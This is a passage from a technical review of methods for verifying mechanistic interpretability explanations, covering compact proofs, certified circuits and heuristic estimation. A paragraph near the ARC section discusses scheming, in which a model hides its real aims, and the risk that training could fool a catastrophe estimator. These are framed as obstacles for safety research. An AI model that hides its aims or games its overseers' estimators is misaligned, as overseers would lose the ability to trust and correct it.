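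Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add criteria from the philosophy of science. They start from a real conflict, in which two research teams analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and published mechanisms that contradict each other. Besides simplicity and success on new data, they want explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation by

log(probability of the observed data under the explanation) − (complexity of the explanation),

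and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. An explanation that researchers can patch up at little cost whenever it fails would do badly. The criterion is sensible, but it depends on the chosen measure of complexity, and different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

One can also accept several explanations. Descriptions of a computation at different levels of detail need not compete. For example, "it sorts the list" is compatible with a line-by-line account of the sorting program. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but predict the same results. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. That does not help someone who wants to know which variables the network uses. Different levels of detail also cannot account for the multiple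 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, think that a valid explanation must also match the network's internal states. They divide the network and the explanation, written as a program, into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's internal values into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into internal values. Each of their four axioms allows an error rate of at most ε on inputs drawn at random:

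- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, the program's state equals the translated state of the network.
- Component equivalence: each program step, given the network's translated state just before it, produces the network's translated state just after it.
- Prefix replaceability: running the program for the first steps and the network for the rest leaves the final output unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single network step with the program's version leaves the final output unchanged.

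The prefix axioms are there because small errors in separate steps can build up.

They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that predicts whether a logic puzzle has a solution. The puzzles were 2-SAT problems, in which every clause has two parts, such as "x₀ or not x₁". Each puzzle had ten clauses and up to five variables. The model was right on 99.76 per cent of test puzzles.

Palumbo and colleagues looked at which positions in the text exchange information and inferred that the first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, only 34 of 512 neurons had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each tended to be active for puzzles that certain assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the model apparently tries them all and answers "satisfiable" if any neuron is active.

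They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler version lists, for each neuron, the assignments that switch it on. The other uses a small decision tree per neuron, because some assignments make a neuron less active. The figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence:

| Step of the program | Internal state differs | Final output changes if the program replaces the step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
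| Try the assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Try the assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Answer "satisfiable" if any neuron is active | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The simple lists get the final answer right more often than the trees, but they misdescribe the neurons for nearly a third of the puzzles. A researcher who checked only the outputs would have chosen the lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately.

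The results also depend on the translations. In the clause-collecting step, the program matches the network almost perfectly if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause, but the error rate is 85 per cent if they don't. Counting them as the same is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference. It is harder to defend having γ set every active neuron to 2, since a value just above 0.5 already counts as active. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the output for 13.5 per cent of puzzles with the simple lists and 25 per cent with the trees. How strongly a neuron fires seems to matter, and a program that uses only true and false values leaves that out.

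The axioms do not make an explanation unique either. Both XOR algorithms satisfy all four, with no errors, on the network at the start of this section. After the first layer, α can compute P as "u, v or w is 1" and Q as w, or it can compute R and S from u and v alone. Palumbo and colleagues present the axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient.

The error rates are also estimated from samples, so the perfect match between the program's clauses and the network's on 80,000 test puzzles does not prove that they match on every puzzle.

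## A small transformer whose accuracy is proved from its algorithm

Running a network on every possible input would show exactly how accurate it is, but most networks have far too many inputs for that. Knowing the network's algorithm should make it possible to prove accuracy with less computation, because an algorithm treats large groups of inputs alike. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such proofs for a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. Their explanation is that the network attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. They chose a network small enough to run on every input as well, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the true accuracy.

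### Three paths through the network

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, scores each of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible ones. The copies averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy across all possible sequences.

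The network has no ReLU layers and only one attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At the last position, the head gives each of the four numbers t₁ to t₄ an attention score, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the numbers' contributions in those proportions. Apart from small corrections for position, the score of an answer c is

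score(c) = w₁·V(t₁, c) + w₂·V(t₂, c) + w₃·V(t₃, c) + w₄·V(t₄, c) + D(t₄, c)

wᵢ = exp(A(t₄, tᵢ)) / (sum of exp(A(t₄, tⱼ)) over all four numbers).

A, V and D are 64-by-64 tables, calculated from the weights, that correspond to three paths through the network. A (the QK circuit) determines which numbers the head attends to, V (the OV circuit) determines how an attended number changes the scores, and D (the direct path) is what the last number adds to the scores, bypassing the head.

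In table A, the attention score hardly depends on the last number and rises by about 1.24 whenever tᵢ goes up by one. Gross and colleagues split the table into simple patterns, ordered by size, and found that the main pattern was about 620 times as large as the next. Each increase of one in tᵢ multiplies a number's relative weight by exp(1.24), or about 3.5. In the sequence 12, 40, 25, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times the weight of the 38, or 92 per cent of the total, and the other two numbers get practically nothing.

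In table V, the largest entry of almost every row is on the diagonal, so when the model attends to 40, the score of the answer 40 rises more than that of any other answer. This fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The entries of D matter little because they are typically about 2.5, while the diagonal entries of V are about 22 higher than the rest. Position also matters little. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on the attention scores, accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

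### A calculation that never overshoots

All this evidence comes from the usual methods of inspecting tables and deleting parts. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads the weights and outputs a number. They then prove that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. The proof for a particular network consists of this theorem and a record of running the program on that network's weights, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

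Two such programs don't rely on any explanation of the network. One always outputs 0, which is correct but useless. The other runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and outputs the exact accuracy, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

Programs between these extremes calculate some quantities exactly and approximate others, based on the explanation. They set whatever the explanation leaves out to the value that lowers accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing instead fills the unexplained parts with values from other inputs. Because the program always uses the worst case, its guarantee is still true when the explanation is wrong, but the accuracy it guarantees is low.

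### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The cubic proof gets its name from looping over triples of numbers instead of whole sequences. Take the sequence 12, 40, 25, 38 again, and some wrong answer c. For each number t in the sequence, define

T(t) = exp(A(38, t)) · [V(t, 40) − V(t, c) + D(38, 40) − D(38, c)].

If we ignore position, the network scores 40 above c exactly when T(12) + T(40) + T(25) + T(38) is positive. For the sequence 12, 40, 12, 38, the sum is T(40) + T(38) + 2·T(12), and for 25, 40, 25, 38 it is T(40) + T(38) + 2·T(25). The sum for the original sequence is the average of these two, so if the network is right on both simpler sequences, it must be right on the original.

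The program therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For position, it assumes the worst order. This proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, this kind of proof guaranteed 88.4 per cent in under two minutes, while brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

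To run in less than cubic time, the program can't loop over triples, so it needs the rest of the explanation. Because attention rises steadily with size, the program can consider all numbers well below the largest together and assume the most harmful one. It needs a table that specifies how far below is far enough. Finding a good table can take longer than brute force, but that doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to check the table. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong. This happens for about 7 per cent of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

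The program also has to add quantities that depend on different pairs of numbers. Suppose it needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but looping over all three variables would take too long, so it loops over only two at a time. Let f be 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and let g be 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Minimizing each term separately gives a lower bound of 0. But y must be the same in both terms, so the sum is always 10. A verifier loses precision in the same way when it bounds two terms without accounting for their shared input.

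The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), into the first term:

min (f + g) ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

In the example, g doesn't depend on z, so the first minimum is 10, the second is 0, and the bound is exact. If z could shift g by 0.5 in either direction, the bound would be 9.5, which is again the true minimum. The trick works well when g varies little with z, and the researcher can use the explanation to identify quantities that behave like that. The trick raised the guaranteed accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof from 35 to 70 per cent.

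Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each network: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, and its last column is explained below.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
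| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The guarantees are averages over all sequences, with every sequence equally likely. They also assume exact arithmetic, since Gross and colleagues left rounding to future work.

### Grading the explanation

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that produces 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof looks up the tables A, V and D and the small position corrections, about 2¹⁴ values in all. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that short proofs require understanding.

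The bound can also measure how faithful an explanation is. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with its main pattern, in which attention depends only on a number's size, and assume that the rest of the table reduces accuracy as much as it could. If the main pattern describes a network almost perfectly, the rest is small and lowers the bound only slightly.

Networks that fit the explanation better should get higher guarantees from a proof of the same length, and they did. For the simplest of these proofs, the trend line puts the guarantee at about 54 per cent of the true accuracy when the main pattern is 500 times as large as the next, and at 59 per cent when it is 750 times as large. The relationship is loose, accounting for about 41 per cent of the variation between networks.

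Such grades are comparable only between proofs of similar length. Across all the strategies, the proofs that used more of the explanation gave worse bounds, because they were also much shorter and had to discard more. A good grade also doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Noise that adds up

For some parts of the network, the calculation was hard to shorten. Gross and colleagues never found an efficient way to bound table V without calculating all of it. They learned more about why this is hard from the attention table.

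Table A is the product of four smaller matrices. To avoid multiplying them out, a proof can keep the main patterns in each matrix and bound the effect of the leftovers. In the most closely studied network, the combined leftovers could shift the gap between two attention scores by at most about 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers such as 39 and 40 differ by about 7, so the leftovers have little effect.

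That is harder to prove. A bound based on the most that each leftover matrix can stretch a vector allows a shift of 43. Two faster methods, which take time proportional to the number of weights, allow shifts of 97 and 2,732, the latter more than six times the difference between the scores for the numbers 0 and 63. Multiplying some of the matrices together first lowers the limit to 5.7 but takes more computation. When Gross and colleagues switched to the method that allows 97, the guaranteed accuracy for this network fell from 64 to 29 per cent.

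The gap comes from positive and negative terms cancelling. Suppose every entry of four leftover matrices is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the three sums in their product each run over 32 values. Each entry of the product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 or −0.0001. The sum has a magnitude of about 3.3 if all the signs agree, but typically about 0.02 if they are random.

A proof has to allow for the errors adding up unless it can rule this out, and the simplest way to do so may be to carry out the full matrix multiplication. The leftover matrices look like random noise, so they contain nothing to explain. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't add up. If they are right, better interpretability research would not remove the obstacle, at least for worst-case proofs.

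### Permutations and clock arithmetic

The method has also helped to settle a disagreement between two teams' published explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later studied such networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

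Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The network's weights contain five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement shuffles these points among themselves. Undoing the two inputs from a candidate answer leaves a rearrangement that keeps all five points in place if the candidate is right. Otherwise it moves some points onto others, and neurons assigned to those pairs lower the candidate's score.

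The score depends only on what remains, so an ideal network of this kind behaves the same way for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one run is enough to check it. The program then calculates how far the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. It counts an input pair as correct if this difference is smaller than the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the ideal network. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force.

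Of 100 networks, about half got a guaranteed accuracy near 100 per cent and the rest got 0. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by having no neurons for some pairs of points, so their own understanding had been incomplete.

The same test gave 0 per cent on every network for one of the earlier explanations, which says that each neuron responds identically to certain families of permutations. That observation is correct but not specific enough to yield a proof. The earlier team had supported the explanation by changing values inside the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation can't fit, and the results again seemed to support it, so the interventions had been weak evidence for the explanation.

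A poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program by hand, and a clumsy translation can assume far worse cases than necessary.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a ReLU layer that earlier studies had treated as a black box. Their networks add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock adds hours. They found that the layer approximates an integral:

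∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π.

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area under it.

This makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running any inputs. The main part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's error is limited by its width and position, which the program reads from the weights. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proved limit on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the typical size of the integral, depending on k, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. A limit below 100 per cent is still somewhat informative. Most of the gap arises because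 errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, which they could not account for without a lot of computation. The limit also covers only one step of the calculation, so it does not guarantee the network's accuracy.

### One layer at a time

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, for one kind of network and one task. In June 2026, *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposed a general method that could, in principle, turn any crosscoder trained on a model into a proof. A crosscoder is a sparse replacement network that reproduces the values in many layers of a model from a single list of features, which are patterns that people can often interpret.

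The proof works through the model layer by layer and tracks how far the crosscoder's values can be from the real ones:

error after layer l ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + (new error in layer l),

where K is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in every layer, the limit is 4 after four layers and 328 after eight. The noise problem from the four matrices returns here with every added layer.

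The new error comes partly from several features acting on the same neuron. The recipe calculates each neuron's output from its strongest feature alone and counts the others as error. In a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total contribution on average. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 80 per cent, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about a fifth.

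With such crosscoders, the recipe gives informative bounds within a single ReLU layer, but its bounds for the whole model are so loose that they guarantee nothing. It also doesn't yet cover attention or the rescaling steps between layers. The looseness isn't all due to worst-case assumptions, since putting the crosscoder's values back into the model recovered over 90 per cent of the first ReLU layer's contribution to performance but only 13 per cent of the last one's.

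### Estimates in place of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, which are reasoned estimates that treat unexplained errors as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are related. In the example with four leftover matrices, a heuristic guarantee would put the typical error at about 0.02, while the worst-case guarantee allows for 3.3. Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked on a general theory of such reasoning in 2022, under the name "presumption of independence". A heuristic estimate can be wrong, so it has to be judged by some standard other than proof.

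The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that also funded Gross and colleagues, takes random sampling as that standard. In 2025 its research turned towards the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than sampling can, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. This goal is based on a conjecture that the centre calls the matching sampling principle. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, the centre's Jacob Hilton explains the principle as the idea that a method that uses a network's internal structure should be able to estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well.

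The advantage would be greatest for rare events, which random tests usually miss, because a method that works from the weights doesn't need those events to occur during testing.

One way to work without samples is to carry summary statistics, such as the average and the spread, through the network. For instance, if a node's sum follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without running any inputs that its ReLU output averages about 0.40. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) demonstrated, in theory and in experiments, a sample-free method that estimates the average loss of certain networks much more efficiently than sampling.

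These networks are very wide and have random weights, so they have learned nothing. They consist entirely of noise, which makes them a good test of the noise problem. In a trained network, the method would also have to find and track the learned structure, and the result doesn't yet show that it can.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use such estimates in training. Developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This could make the presumption of independence unreliable, because training might lower the estimate by making errors line up in ways that the estimator ignores. The plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays reliable under such training. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

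Critics have also asked which behaviours an explanation of limited size would cover. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Explaining the scheming may not help explain the model's performance, so an explanation built around performance could leave it out. An explanation that covered every irrelevant detail to be safe would be far too large. A researcher who had returned to the centre replied that the centre had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, but didn't know whether the critic would find them more comforting.

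## Parts of vision networks certified to act like the whole

For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, researchers had to understand the whole algorithm and write each proof strategy by hand. It is easier to automate checks of a more modest claim, that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit by switching off parts of the network and checking whether the output is preserved on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a verifier, which tries to prove that the circuit and the network agree on every input in a region.

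### Network and circuit side by side

A verifier normally examines one network, whereas this claim compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the network, fix the parts outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and join the copy to the original so that both receive the same input. To the verifier, the pair is one larger network with two sets of outputs. It then tries to prove that

|network(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

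The region consists of all images that differ from a few example images by at most ε in any pixel, and δ is a chosen tolerance. For a classifier, the compared output is the score of the correct class.

Suppose a circuit consists of only the first node of the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.9). At x = 0.5, the circuit and the network both output 0.5. Over the region from 0 to 1, however, the gap between their outputs grows to 0.1 at x = 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, a test at x = 0.5 therefore accepts the circuit, but a verifier that checks the whole region rejects it. Because the network and the circuit share an input, a verifier that tracks x can cancel the first node and bound the gap by the maximum of ReLU(x − 0.9), which is 0.1. Bounding the two outputs separately would allow a gap of 1.1.

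The search for a circuit resembles the search for a sufficient set of pixels. It starts with the whole network, goes through the parts from the last layer to the first, and permanently removes each part that the claim still holds without. Hadad and colleagues ran this search twice for each group of examples, once checking the claim only at the examples and once proving it for the region around them. Each group was three images of the same class, and each dataset had at least 100 groups. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a small set of weights that slides across an image and responds to one local pattern.

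| Images | Parts in network | Largest pixel change ε | Sampled circuit: parts | Sampled circuit: faithful across region | Certified circuit: parts | Certified circuit: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 |
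| Taxiing aircraft | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 |

The sampled circuits took under a second each. All the certified circuits were faithful across their regions, as expected, because the procedure never removes a part without a proof. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, since each of them had matched the network at its own examples.

The regions are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region for traffic signs is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. With wider regions, the certified circuits keep so much of the network that they explain little. For the digits at ε = 0.05, no sampled circuit stayed faithful, but the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. For the aircraft images at ε = 0.01, the certified circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters.

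The tolerances are also generous, at 2 points of score for the photographs and digits and 5 for the traffic signs, so a circuit within tolerance could still rank a different class first. For the digits, Hadad and colleagues tried a criterion closer to the network's decision, which required the top class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits had 12.0 neurons on average, against 5.2 for the sampled ones. The claim that certification adds little to circuit size therefore depends on the criterion.

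Hadad and colleagues examined a certified circuit for a photograph of a bird and found that it included one more first-layer filter than the sampled circuit. They altered the photograph slightly to disturb the network, and most of the change fell below the bird. Of the four filters in that layer, only the extra one responded strongly and positively there. This fits the idea that the filter steadies the output, but the evidence comes from a single picture and they present it as informal.

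### Letting the removed parts vary

Fixing the removed parts at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because a part may never take that value in normal use. Using a part's average value is more natural but still tests only one value. Hadad and colleagues' other guarantee covers every combination of values that the removed parts can take together when the network runs on some image in a region.

This takes a different arrangement of the two copies. The full network runs on any image z in the region, and wires carry the values of its non-circuit parts into the matching places in the circuit copy, which runs on the fixed example x. The verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's normal output on x. In the toy network, with x fixed at 0.5 and z anywhere from 0 to 1, the removed node can take any value from 0 to 0.1. The circuit's output can then reach 0.6, so the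 circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

By this standard, circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero held up in 38 to 58 per cent of cases, and those found by setting them to average values in 33 to 63 per cent. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31 per cent of the checks on the photographs. The certified circuits were again of similar size, but for the photographs they averaged 65.6 of the 72 filters, about nine-tenths of the network, and each took an hour and a half to compute.

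I would not read too much into the guarantee itself.

The removed parts take their values from images almost identical to the example, with pixel changes of 0.005 to 0.03. As the allowed change shrinks, those values approach the ones the parts have on the example itself, and with no change at all even an empty circuit would pass. On the digits, reducing the pixel change from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the average certified circuit from 23.2 neurons to 11.3. So the proof shows that small disturbances in the removed parts don't matter. This is weaker than showing that those parts carry no information about the image.

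### Four meanings of "smallest"

People want small circuits because they are easier to read, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings using a network with six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Node v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its own nodes equals x₂ on all four inputs.

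| Notion | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular node breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

In the locally minimal example, removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ XOR x₁, which is the wrong output, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which gives the right one. The pair v₂ and v₄ gives x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. Neither node gives x₂ alone, but v₁ does. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with v₁ to v₅ and state that this circuit meets no stricter notion. This is a mistake, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

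On this network, removing nodes one at a time drops v₆ and then stops at five nodes, although one is enough. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees only local minimality. Binary search removes parts in large blocks and needs about seven checks for 72 filters instead of 72, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

Adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here, v₁ alone is faithful, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. With a monotonic test, a single pass of removals gives a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for pixels. If removing a part makes the circuit unfaithful, removing it after other parts are gone will also make the circuit unfaithful.

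A sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when more pixels are added, since fixing more pixels leaves fewer possible images. Hadad and colleagues prove the same for circuits when the test demands both guarantees at once and the region for the removed parts contains the region for the inputs. A part added to the circuit computes its own value, which was already among the values allowed for it, so the set of possible outputs cannot grow.

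The theorem also requires that any mixture of node values from two inputs in the region be produced by some single input in the region. Ordinary networks can easily violate this condition. For instance, if two nodes both copy x, no input sets one to 0 and the other to 1. For a trained network, subset-minimality therefore depends on an assumption that may well be false, although the circuit's certified agreement with the network doesn't require it.

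### A lower bound on size

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. Under a monotonic test, a group is a blocking set if the full network fails once the group is removed. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, so the smallest collection that does this is also a smallest faithful circuit.

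Suppose a network needs part a and also needs either b or c. Checking single parts finds one blocking set, {a}, so any faithful circuit has at least one part. But {a} alone fails the test. Checking pairs then finds {b, c}, and the smallest collection with a part from each set has two parts, such as {a, b}. This collection passes the test, so it is a smallest circuit. If the search stops early, it has found only some of the blocking sets, and the size of its collection is a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. In the XOR network, where the test is not monotonic, the method would wrongly suggest a minimum of five nodes, because removing any of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network.

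Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 single digit images, with groups of up to three neurons. The 34 neurons form 6,579 such groups, each needing a verifier call of up to 30 seconds, so they ran the calls on 14 parallel workers. No circuit was smaller than its bound. Some circuits from the ordinary one-pass search matched the bound, which proves they are the smallest possible if the test is monotonic. Hadad and colleagues excluded one case in which the procedure returned an empty circuit because that was enough to satisfy the test.

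### How hard the search is

Testing every group of neurons is feasible with 34 neurons but not with thousands. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. They classified many versions of the circuit question for plain layered networks by how much computation each requires in the worst case.

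| Question | Inputs covered | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output? | one | NP-complete |
| The same question | all | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | one | #P-complete |
| Find a faithful circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | one | solvable quickly |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | one | coNP-complete, but manageable if the group is small |

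An NP-complete question is as hard as the logic puzzles used earlier to show that verification is slow in the worst case, but researchers can translate it into such a puzzle and use the very good solvers available. They can't do this for the version that covers all inputs. For that version, even checking a proposed circuit means showing that no possible input is a counterexample, so the search contains a second hard problem.

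If P and NP differ, which remains unproven, the results rule out any method that is fast on every network and always finds a smallest circuit. They also rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed distance of the smallest size, and schemes that get as close to it as the user likes given more computing time. The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues note that transformers contain layers of the kind they studied, so the results are also relevant to searches for neuron-level circuits in language models.

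Despite these results, a method could still do well on the networks that people train, if those have some helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues think that the evidence so far points the other way. They also use the results to explain the familiar pattern in which circuits that look convincing can contain many unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the sample. Removing one component at a time is fast, so it can't be expected to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can have these flaws.

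### The limit on network size

The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' experiments has 72 filters, and their digit network has 10,479 weights. They acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but argue that verifiers are getting better quickly and that their method will work on larger models as verifiers improve. This is reasonable for image classifiers like those in the verification contest, but harder to accept for transformers. Verifiers already struggle with tiny transformers, and comparing a network with its circuit means verifying two copies at once.

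Work on transformers in 2026 has instead made narrower claims. Working at the scale of the language model GPT-2, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) certified a circuit of three connections that handles closing quotation marks. The check covered 1,280 listed prompts in about 67 seconds. The circuit uses a program in place of learned attention and has no rescaling steps, so the proof applies to this adapted circuit, not the original model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for GPT-2 Small. For a known circuit of 13 attention heads that works out who receives something in a sentence, 357 random samples were enough to certify an average score of at least 0.95, though a high average can hide a low score on some prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves over neighbourhoods of inputs in a synthetic transformer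 with up to four layers. Its proposed next step is to certify circuits that span several heads.

### Stable when the examples change

Guarantees for large networks can cover a circuit's stability as well as its agreement with the whole network. The circuit that a method finds depends on the examples it starts from, and replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with others can produce a different "crocodile circuit". *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a circuit is stable under such edits, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example.

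The procedure works with any method of finding circuits. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it. The procedure leaves out components that the runs select inconsistently. Because it reuses computations, the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run.

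The guarantee comes from a simple observation. If someone changes one example, the two datasets become identical whenever the random deletion removes that example, which happens with probability p. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p. For r edits, the component keeps a majority as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With this τ, pʳ must be at least 0.55, which allows one edit. Protecting against 59 edits at the same τ would mean deleting 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which requires a large dataset.

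They describe the certified circuit as unchanged by such edits, but the formula supports a slightly weaker claim. Imagine a method that selects a component unless one odd photograph is present. Before the photograph is added, every run selects the component. Afterwards, only the 60 per cent of runs that happen to delete the photograph still select it. That is a majority, but it is below the 95 per cent threshold, so running the procedure again would drop the component.

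The procedure seems to discard distracting components. For the class "digital watch", the components it discarded responded mostly to hands and wrists, while those it kept responded to watch faces and dials. On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for identifying who receives something used 13 per cent of the connections, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary method's circuit. Both circuits got every answer right.

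The image results are harder to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits reached 95 per cent accuracy, while the full network, ResNet-101, reached 78. On a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the figures were 94 and 7 per cent. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong does not reproduce the network's behaviour, although Anani and colleagues count these results as a success. The test also runs each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

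## Readable replacement layers for language models

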